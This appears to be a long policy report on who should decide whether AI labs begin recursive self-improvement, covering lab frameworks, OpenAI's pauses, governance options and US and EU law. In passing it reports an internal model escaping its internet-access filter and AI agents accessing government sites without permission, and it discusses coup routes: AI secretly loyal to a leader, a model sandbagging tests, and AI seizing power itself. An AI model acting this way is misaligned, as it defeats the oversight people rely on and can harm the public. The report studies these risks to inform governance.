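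The report also revealed a failure in the filters Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The filters did not run on some of its traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The failure was unrelated to RSI, but it shows that a lab can fail to follow a good rule for eleven months. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it, because outsiders would have struggled to discover it.

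METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report's February edition did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. If the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, as METR thinks plausible, Anthropic was about four months late in announcing it.

Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. It redacted much more from METR's later assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was going. Brinsa quotes METR's complaint that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much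 more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its general pace and the models it expected to build, not on the performance of current models.

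A day earlier, Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Acting on expectation is also more cautious, because it takes many months of data to confirm that progress has doubled, and a fast loop could be well under way by then.

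### What did meeting the threshold change?

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. The policy's clearest requirement is outside review. If a risk report covers a model that meets the threshold, and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need, Anthropic must show a nearly complete version to at least one outside reviewer. The Trust must approve the reviewer, who can't have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days, and the reviewer can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

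That would improve on a review Anthropic could veto. But the duty applies only if Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold, and it has said that Mythos 5.2 has not. The November announcement therefore does not clearly trigger a review until a risk report covers a more advanced model.

Anthropic's promises to delay cover models it "will imminently develop", so they could apply before a model is built. But they require clear evidence of what competitors have or are about to build, and Anthropic will rarely have that evidence. In all other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

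### OpenAI's rules and Google DeepMind's

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, classifies self-improvement as "Critical" when AI research is fully automated. One sign would be an AI research scientist better than any person. Another would be a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

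OpenAI's commitment is stronger than Anthropic's, but it takes effect much later, when progress reaches five times its 2024 pace rather than twice its earlier pace. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI can relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

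In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, though OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. The new framework has three tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the top tier if it outperforms the most expert people on most complex projects and can evade human control without monitors reliably noticing. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It has also treated some models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out that they had.

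That is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but the rule is mainly about release and covers internal deployment only in some cases. A self-improving loop could run inside the company for months before anyone outside used the result.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two thresholds for AI that contributes to AI research. A model reaches the first, for accelerating research, when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second, for automating research, when it could do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. The framework gives no number for "substantially", which leaves the company a lot of discretion, and the company's own governance bodies judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

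Google's published summary for Gemini 4 Argon lists neither threshold as reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. In October, FutureSearch estimated about a 31% chance that Google would report reaching either threshold before the end of 2027. Google may be further from automated research than Anthropic is, or it may be measuring something different.

### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI has gone further than its rivals in actually stopping work. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on August 7 OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests put the model past the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This is the best example so far of a capability threshold leading a lab to stop work.

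Eleven days later, with the Hugging Face break-in now public, OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company tightened network access and permissions across its research systems and admitted that its safety rules were out of date. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that it moved resources to safety work. By September 11, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra.

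The new precautions soon failed. On September 20, an internal research model found a gap in the filter meant to restrict its internet access. The mechanism for stopping it did not work either, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. It also disclosed that AI agents had accessed government websites without permission.

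During that pause, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

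On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Requiring this documentation before training continues is still a useful change, because a model can do harm before anyone considers releasing it.

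OpenAI set out more permanent measures on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They cover research, use by staff, and release, and a model must pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. OpenAI can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

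Thirty-five seconds is fast for a company but long enough for AI to do some damage. At Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens for a day's research, one agent would produce about 600 tokens in that time, enough for several commands. Together, 1,200 agents, as in the Hugging Face incident, would produce more than a day of one person's work. The automatic cut-off matters more, because it works without anyone having to notice a problem and give the order.

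These episodes show that a leading lab can stop its most advanced training and remain a leading lab. They are much weaker evidence that it would stop when it had a lot to lose. Eleven days is about an eighth of a three-month lead. OpenAI was also short of compute in September and had closed its $200-a-month plan to new subscribers (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). If it could use some of the idle training chips to serve customers, it lost even less by pausing.

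OpenAI also decided alone when it was safe to resume. The September failure came within weeks of the August overhaul, so its confidence in August was at least partly misplaced. A better test would be a pause of several months, with someone outside the company deciding whether the repairs were good enough.

### Who inside a lab could say no?

The people who decide under Anthropic's policy are also among the company's owners. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and McCandlish are co-founders. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders control a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of most directors, which the Trust controls. The founders lose this control only if the number of them in their holding company stays below three for 90 days.

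The Trust could in principle check them by using the board to replace a chief executive who took reckless risks, and its members may not directly own Anthropic stock. But the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety.

The founders' control could make a pause easier, because public shareholders couldn't force them to keep racing. But almost nobody could make the founders stop if they wanted to continue, so the arrangement's safety depends on their judgement.

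OpenAI's structure gives more formal power to a nonprofit. Under the restructuring completed in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors, and a safety committee can halt the release of a model. But a model whose release is halted could still do research inside the company. OpenAI's history also suggests that formal power has limits. Its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

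Employees may therefore be one of the strongest checks at either lab. OpenAI's researchers helped delay GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic must show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, let staff report violations anonymously, and protect them from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. These protections are valuable, but employees often own shares too, and those who object most strongly may leave.

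Siddiqui reports that resignations and public warnings from former researchers came before OpenAI became more cautious in September, when Altman told staff he might try to coordinate a pause with rival labs. Resignations can put pressure on a company, but they also leave it with fewer internal critics.

Anthropic has faced the sharpest organised criticism. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories object that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the promise Anthropic withdrew in February. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from safety researchers and from people who want AI to advance faster.

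The charge that Anthropic is racing is hard to dispute. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as showing that RSI is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. It is less clear that Anthropic is more dangerous than those rivals. OpenAI is pursuing the same goal, and METR has not published a comparable assessment of any other lab.

Anthropic mainly answers such criticism with its argument against pausing alone. It also says in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their safety and whether that case is good enough. OpenAI has moved in a similar direction, saying in a policy statement that it will push for international standards on when AI development should slow or stop, even if they hold back its own models.

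## Who other than the lab could take the decision?

For now, a lab that could start recursive self-improvement (RSI) would decide for itself whether to go ahead. The best alternative in the short run is probably a national authority that can refuse permission and already has staff inside the labs. It could decide within weeks and would never need to run the AI itself. But it could not stop a rival abroad, and a government might misuse it.

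### Why not leave it to the lab?

One reason to involve people outside the lab is consent. Frontier labs employ thousands of people, but losing control of AI could harm everybody. *The perpetual technological cage*, an online essay, argues that unless superintelligence comes from a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the gains. Its author signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses AI companies of praising democracy while imposing dangerous technology on people who never agreed to it.

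Nobody has agreed to a delay, either. If RSI could bring a cure forward by five years, some patients would die because of a decision to wait. The consent argument therefore shows only that whoever decides should be accountable both to the people RSI would put at risk and to those a delay would harm, not that the decision should always be no.

The lab also profits from going ahead. In mid-November 2026, according to Salvaggio, Anthropic was aiming for a stock market valuation of $1.4 trillion. Willison (2026), a blogger on AI, quotes the company's explanation of "compute multipliers", which are improvements that let it train the same model with less compute. With a fourfold multiplier, it needs 25 units of compute instead of 100. Anthropic describes compute multipliers as a competitive advantage that is hard to copy, and expects to find them faster as it approaches recursive self-improvement.

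A catastrophe would ruin the shareholders too, but they can't lose more than their shares are worth. If those shares are worth $1.4 trillion, a 1% chance of losing everything costs them $14 billion on average. They would still gain on average if RSI raised the company's value by slightly more than 1%, however much everyone else stood to lose.

A third objection is that nobody elected the labs. The journalist Kelsey Piper thinks the public doesn't even know what they are planning. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, Piper (2026) writes that OpenAI and Anthropic intend AI to do most of the work of developing better AI. People would depend on AI-written reports that arrive faster than they can read them, and two years of work might take two weeks.

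Piper is convinced that people would try to stop the labs if they understood this, but that is a guess, and some might feel differently after hearing about the possible cures. "Losing control" also overstates what the labs say they want, since Pachocki considers keeping people involved the core challenge. But Piper's account of how little people would see is close to the labs' own predictions, and a lab that publishes its plan still hasn't asked for permission.

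Anthropic partly agrees. In its essay on RSI, it says that "people outside AI companies should be involved in this deliberation" and promises to talk with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other labs. It also says that any credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The company's research institute has asked who should know if RSI begins, and its findings will help shape Anthropic's decisions. Under these plans, outsiders can advise Anthropic, but the company still makes the decision.

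### How could control of AI become control of a country?

The fourth reason is that an intelligence explosion could concentrate power. Chan and colleagues point out that the checks within and between governments and companies work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. After an intelligence explosion, one state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. People with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers. Later, a government that had automated its work would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

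*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) explains how a small group, or even one person, might exploit this. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. The paper describes three ways AI could remove that obstacle.

The simplest way to stage a coup with military robots is to make them openly loyal to a leader. A head of state could insist that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and in a crisis the military could deploy them before anyone settled what they should do when an order is illegal. The leader wouldn't have to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest didn't intervene.

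AI could also be secretly loyal to one person. A chief executive might replace researchers with AI systems that follow orders, then tell them to build a hidden loyalty to the executive into the next generation. Each generation would pass it on, until an army bought robots that secretly obeyed the executive instead of its commanders. RSI makes this easier because it removes the employees who might have noticed. But the hidden loyalty may not survive from one generation to the next, just as the goals an honest lab gives its AI may not.

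The third route is exclusive access to AI that is very good at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Rising costs and faster progress could leave only one or two leading projects. Security rules could keep most of the staff on those projects from using the best models, while their leaders demanded unrestricted use. The leaders might even tell a model to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimated it.

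All three routes need AI well beyond today's, and the first two also need governments or armies to rely on it. Chan and colleagues note that rivals soon getting similar AI could help preserve the existing checks. Fast recursive self-improvement would weaken that protection, because even a short delay would leave rivals far behind.

Solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger of a coup, because an AI that perfectly obeys one person is what a plotter wants. If alignment failed, the plot could still harm everyone. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that the AI might take power for itself, because plotters would have to trust it at a time when they couldn't easily use people to control it.

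Forethought's list of likely plotters includes heads of state and military officials as well as the leaders of AI projects. The risk of concentrated power is therefore a reason not to let any single group, whether a company or a government, control the resulting AI. A right to refuse is also safer than a right to use the AI, because an authority that can only refuse can't turn the AI on its opponents.

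### What would outsiders do worse?

Outsiders know less than the lab. Even METR's staff disagreed about what some of Anthropic's internal data meant, and the public has seen much less of it. Inspectors based permanently in a lab could narrow this gap, though they might come to share the company's views.

Outsiders are also slow. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion would outpace ordinary policymaking, so governments have to prepare their powers in advance. A body that first had to hire staff and agree on procedures would be too slow to help in an emergency.

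Secrets are harder to keep when more people have them. If ten governments each had an independent 2% chance of leaking a lab's methods, the chance of at least one leak would be 18%. But the people deciding need evidence about safety, which they could often judge without copies of the model or details of how to train it.

Government abuse of these powers is the hardest problem to fix. Chan and colleagues worry that badly designed powers could let a government slow research at every company except its favourite. This would be worse than ordinary favouritism because a few months of protection could give that company a lead no competitor could close.

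### A national veto or a national project?

Chan and colleagues offer the most developed proposal for national oversight. They suggest that governments consider placing independent auditors or supervisors inside AI companies, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants and banks. Governments could also set safety requirements that a lab must meet before continuing development.

When a lab reported that it could start RSI, these supervisors would already know its systems and could check the claim. The authority could then refuse, approve, or let the lab build one successor and then require it to stop. The last option is often the most useful, because people learn from each successor before they decide on the next.

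Anthropic's own policy proposal would have developers bring in independent evaluators and disclose their risk assessments. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, reports that it would also have regulators block the release of models that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. But the power to block releases would not by itself cover recursive self-improvement inside the lab.

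Adam Thierer opposes this kind of control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observes that every technological revolution brings calls for central management or government ownership, always in the name of safety, jobs or similar concerns. That is a good reason to distrust broad powers, but it is less persuasive against a narrow veto over something only a few labs could do, especially when some of those labs say it is dangerous.

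Ackerman wants to go much further and nationalise the companies, arguing that oligarchs shouldn't control a weapon of mass destruction. A US congressional commission has also called for a Manhattan Project for AI, named after the secret programme that built the atomic bomb. If the government ran the project, its director would report to the head of state instead of a board. The head of state could decide within hours, with access to all the evidence and no need to please shareholders.

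However, the government would then be judging its own project. National rivalry could replace profit as the reason to hurry, and secrecy could keep legislators and the public from learning that there was a decision to make. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

Forethought gives a more specific warning in a fictional scenario set in 2030. The US government merges frontier AI development into one project and gives its director, Nathan Reeves, broad authority. Reeves replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build secret loyalty to him into every later system. No outside body can detect this, because none has AI as advanced as the project's. The armed forces adopt the systems, which Reeves then uses to surround the White House and take power.

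The story shows how a government could create the dangerous concentration of power it meant to prevent. It isn't evidence that this would happen, and a well-designed project would divide the director's authority. Forethought advises against centralising AI development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

### Could the labs decide together?

A consortium would leave development with the companies but make them follow shared rules. *Building a democratic global governance of AI through a public-private consortium* mentions two related ideas, Google DeepMind's call for an international "Frontier AI Collaborative" and Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a multilateral network of labs. Neither would automatically settle who votes on recursive self-improvement, so the members would have to agree on that first.

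A lab that was ready to start would show its evidence to experts from the other members, who would vote on whether it could. These experts would understand the evidence better than any other decision-makers. If the lab's nearest rivals were also members, a refusal would bind them too, and the leading lab would have much less reason to hurry.

The labs voting would have interests of their own, though. A lab in second place would gain time to catch up by voting against the leader. If every member expects to need approval soon, they may all prefer a lenient standard. An agreement among competitors to hold back a product could also break competition law, so the labs might need a government's permission.

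Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* raises the more basic objection that when companies warn that AI could destroy civilisation, they also make themselves the "indispensable intermediaries" who must protect us from it, which justifies giving them money, light regulation and control over decisions. The danger could be real even if the companies benefit from warning about it. But a consortium would share authority among the people who already have it, and the public would still have no vote.

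### Sharing the project, or inspecting it

Governments could instead build advanced AI together. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states fund and govern jointly. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Forethought prefers Intelsat, an organisation that countries founded in 1964 to own a global satellite communications system. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Forethought expects its main uses to be commercial, like those of satellites, rather than scientific or military.

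Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that such a project would be beneficial mainly because it would have a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a while, and would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found the project, with votes based on their ownership shares. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a stricter version, in which only one international body in the world may develop advanced AI.

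When the project's researchers were ready to start RSI, the member governments would vote on whether to proceed. The project would have a monopoly, so no lab within the members' borders could overtake it if they took extra time to decide. No president or chief executive could approve the start alone.

The weakness is that the project has to exist before anyone needs it. Intelsat began under interim agreements in 1964, and its permanent ones took effect only in 1973. Its members also shared their technical information, which would be reckless with a dangerous AI. The founders could instead encrypt the model and divide it among themselves, so that none could run it alone. Forethought's own warning about coups also applies, since having only one leading project makes them more likely. Much depends on whether the smaller members could block the largest in practice.

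An international agency would inspect AI projects without running one itself. In 2023, three of OpenAI's leaders suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems and restrict their use. A lab ready to start RSI would notify the agency, whose inspectors would examine the evidence and recommend whether the lab should go ahead.

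An international agency could judge labs in different countries by the same standard, but it would struggle to enforce a refusal. The IAEA refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, the countries with the leading labs, each have a veto. Anthropic says training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, so an agency might not learn that a lab had started one.

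### Asking the public

Members of the public could also decide, through a citizens' assembly in which people chosen by lot hear from experts, discuss a question and vote. This would be one way to find out whether RSI has "strong public buy-in". The members wouldn't own shares in the labs or need to win elections.

Researchers have already tried public deliberation about AI on a small scale. *Recursive Public*, by Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, describes a pilot that asked roughly 1,000 people about their priorities for governing AI, using Polis, an online tool that looks for points of agreement between groups with different views. In Taiwan, more than 450 people discussed policy in groups of ten with an AI facilitator. AI might also connect such discussions to lawmaking. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) describes a Japanese political party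 that collects citizens' problems through a chatbot and uses the conversations to make law.

These projects show that large groups can discuss AI policy, but not that they could judge whether a particular model is safe. An assembly would also be slow. Ireland's assembly on abortion met on five weekends over about five months. If members relied on AI to explain the evidence, the company that supplied it could influence the result. AI companies can also fund these projects, as OpenAI did with the *Recursive Public* pilot. Members would need independent advisers and, ideally, AI from several companies.

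An assembly would be more useful if it met before any lab was ready. It could say how much risk people would accept, what benefits would justify that risk, and which decisions should never be left to one person. A body that can decide faster could then apply those answers when a lab was ready.

### How the options compare

Nobody has used any of these bodies to decide whether to start RSI, so the ratings below are judgements. They assume each body already exists.

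| Who decides | Speed | Technical knowledge | Accountability | Danger of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab alone | Days | Very good | Mainly to its owners and board | High: the same people decide, profit and control the AI |
| National authority with a veto | Weeks | Good, with staff inside the labs | To courts and legislators | Medium: it might favour one company |
| State-run project | Hours or days | Very good, if the researchers stay | Weak if the project is secret | Very high: one government controls the AI and the army |
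| Consortium of labs | Days or weeks | Very good | Weak: members answer to their owners | Medium: members might protect themselves |
| Joint international project | Weeks or months | Very good | To several governments | Medium, or high if one country dominates |
| International agency | Months | Fair, depending on access | To member states | Low, but powerful states might ignore it |
| Citizens' assembly | Months | Poor without independent advice | Representative, but voters can't remove its members | Low, unless someone controls the advice |

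These bodies could also work together. For example, an assembly might set the acceptable level of risk, and a national authority could apply it with help from other labs' experts. That would take longer than leaving the decision to one body, but it would make the decision harder for any one group to capture.

### Six weeks, with a rival two months behind

Suppose a lab reports that its model can build a successor in six weeks, and that a rival is about nine weeks behind.

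A national authority's supervisors would first check both claims. The lab has a reason to exaggerate how close its rival is, because that makes a delay look more dangerous. If both are in the same country, supervisors inside each could compare the two companies directly, which neither company can do.

If the review takes four weeks and the authority approves one successor, the lab finishes that successor in week 10. A foreign rival that faced no review could start in week 9 and finish in week 15, so the lab would still be five weeks ahead.

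Later reviews would be harder to afford. Suppose each successor can build the next one in half the time, and the authority takes four weeks to review each step:

| | Lab with reviews | Rival without reviews |
|---|---|---|
| First successor ready | Week 10 | Week 15 |
| Second successor ready | Week 17 | Week 18 |
| Third successor ready | Week 22.5 | Week 19.5 |

The authority could comfortably review the first successor, but by the third the lab would be three weeks behind its rival. If the rival had to pass the same reviews, the lab would stay nine weeks ahead, and neither would gain by asking for a shorter review. A veto therefore works much better when it covers both companies. If it can't, the authority could still use the first few weeks to make sure the lab's safeguards work, while its government tries to reach an agreement with the rival's.

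If a joint international project received the same report after gaining its monopoly, the rival would already have had to stop or join if it was in a member country. The members could then spend eight weeks deciding without losing a lead to anyone, though people would wait eight weeks longer for any benefits. If the rival was in a country outside the project, it could start one week after those eight weeks ended.

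If the project did not exist yet, governments couldn't set it up in time, because the lab could finish the successor model before they agreed on how to divide the votes. They would still need a national authority that could make the lab wait while they negotiated.

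## What could a national government require?

The United States has no law that clearly lets officials stop a company from starting recursive self-improvement (RSI). Existing laws make labs assess the risks of using AI internally, but let them decide most of the details and report on themselves. A government could require much more, and the best first steps are probably standard reports and inspectors who work inside the labs. Meanwhile, legislators would prepare a legal power to block a lab's next scale-up before anyone needs it.

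### What do existing laws require inside a lab?

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act as they stood in January 2026. All three apply, at least in part, to AI that a lab never releases.

The two state laws have nearly identical rules on internal use. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must review its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally". Every quarter, it must also send regulators a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

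Neither law defines "extensively", so a lab could let a new model run a few experiments, then a few hundred, then most of its research, without a clear point at which the duty begins. Regulators get summaries but not the underlying test results, and neither law requires an independent check. California protects employees who report safety problems but keeps no register of developers, while New York keeps a register but has no equivalent protection.

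The EU's law covers AI that a company puts into service "for own use", which Kwon and Casper think includes most internal use of frontier models. The law exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of a commercial model should not qualify for this exemption, but nobody has tested its limits. The EU's code of practice, which explains how developers can comply, asks them to assess risks throughout a model's life, but they have to give regulators a detailed report only when they put a model on the market.

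| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use that counts | "Extensive" use, undefined | "Extensive" use, undefined | Probably most use in the company's own operations |
| What regulators routinely receive | Confidential summary each quarter | Confidential summary each quarter | General description of safety procedures |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report even if the lab never releases the model |

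These intervals are too long for fast recursive self-improvement. At ten times today's pace, a lab would make what is now two and a half years of progress between quarterly summaries, and five months of progress before California's deadline for reporting an incident. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Even at the pace of early 2026, Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

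All three systems also let the company judge when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. Kwon and Casper imagine a lab that assesses a model in January and then retrains it a little every day. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change seemed important. A law could close this gap by requiring that the current model be compared with the last one regulators reviewed, not with the previous day's version.

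### How a voluntary US system became a licence to release

In an executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump created a "voluntary framework" for government access to frontier models before release, and stated that the order did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from the public. On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to launch it widely.

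Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the company may release it. A lab that has seen what happened to Anthropic will find a "voluntary" request hard to refuse. In October, when Lawfare published Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration still had not released the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

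Conner's description is convincing, but the system has a weak legal basis. After the order, the online law journal Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully require permits without a statute. In the same journal, Olaizola Rosenblat's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) praised the order for creating the framework for a workable system but criticised it for not making that system mandatory. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic the worst kind of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the model's release.

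RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied too, but did not want government vetting of a model's first users to become normal practice. The company presented the limited launch as the best way to work with the administration towards wider access.

The main weakness of these interventions for RSI is that they all concerned the release of models. A lab that can't release a model can still use it to build the next one, and may have more compute to do so because it isn't serving the model to customers. In ten of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews, researchers described a trade-off between using scarce compute to serve customers and using it for research. A rule that only blocks releases could therefore speed up RSI a little.

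### Bills before Congress

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act addresses RSI most directly. As introduced in the U.S. House, the bill would let federal evaluators ask a developer how much AI had helped to build a model and how much of that work no human had reviewed. Rep. George Whitesides's office says the bill responds to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research.

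But the duty would apply only to developers that sign an agreement with the government to have their models tested before release, and the bill does not require anyone to sign. It would give officials better information from the labs that signed, but none from a lab that did not sign.

The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers their decisions about internal use (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The government would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and license independent organisations to verify compliance. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage (PolicyRisk, *FRONTIER Act*).

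A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow down or shut off a system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). To give that order in time, officials would need to know what was happening inside the lab, so the bill would work best alongside reporting or inspection.

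Congress has not passed any of the three bills. They lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next one, which Democrats will control. All three have sponsors from both parties, which improves their chances, but President Trump could still veto them.

### Reports, audits and inspectors

Standardized reporting is the mildest requirement that could show officials when recursive self-improvement is starting. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring labs to report measures of automation to governments and outside auditors. They also want labs to disclose how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and how they decide to give an AI system a bigger role. If every lab reported the same figures, officials could notice when one suddenly sped up.

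A government could check a lab's reports against other evidence, because the reports would miss whatever the lab measured badly or chose to hide. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Severin Field (2026) recommends that federal evaluators run their own test of the length of tasks AI can complete, and regularly hold anonymous interviews with researchers at the top companies. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, wants the government to require incident reports and have the power to investigate serious incidents.

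An outside audit would test whether a lab does what it says. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball compares the present system to one in which Walmart had to publish its accounts but nobody audited them. He gives the example of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Within a day, a campaign group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 by departing from its own safety policy. People argued about the accusation online because no trusted body could settle it.

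An audit might have caught the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters, since the auditor would only have had to check whether the filters ran on all the traffic. An audit would be less useful if the lab followed poor rules, and it could miss anything that changed after the auditors left.

A government could require resident inspectors, like those at nuclear plants and large banks. They could see unreleased models, attend discussions about giving AI more of the research, and find out quickly when a safeguard failed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedding outside auditors, but a law could stop a lab from choosing its own inspectors or dismissing them.

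The nuclear comparison is limited because reactor inspectors rely on well-understood physics, and nobody has a comparable theory of how a frontier model will behave. Bank regulation offers little ready-made guidance either. When US bank regulators revised their rules on managing the risks of statistical models in 2026, they left out generative and agentic AI because it was "novel and rapidly evolving". Inspectors at AI labs would also face the same volume of AI-written work that the labs' own staff already struggle to review.

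### Do the people understand what they built?

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes handling this volume of work by sampling it. Auditors would test whether the people responsible for the sampled work understood what they had approved.

There is some evidence that AI weakens this understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. The developers were learning something new, so the effect on experienced researchers may be smaller.

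A comprehension audit would work like this:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a new training method. They pick some at random and others because there are signs that nobody reviewed them properly.
2. The auditors study the code, experiments and records without telling the team.
3. The team gets too little notice to cram, then answers questions in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Its members may use AI to find and display files, but not to produce answers.
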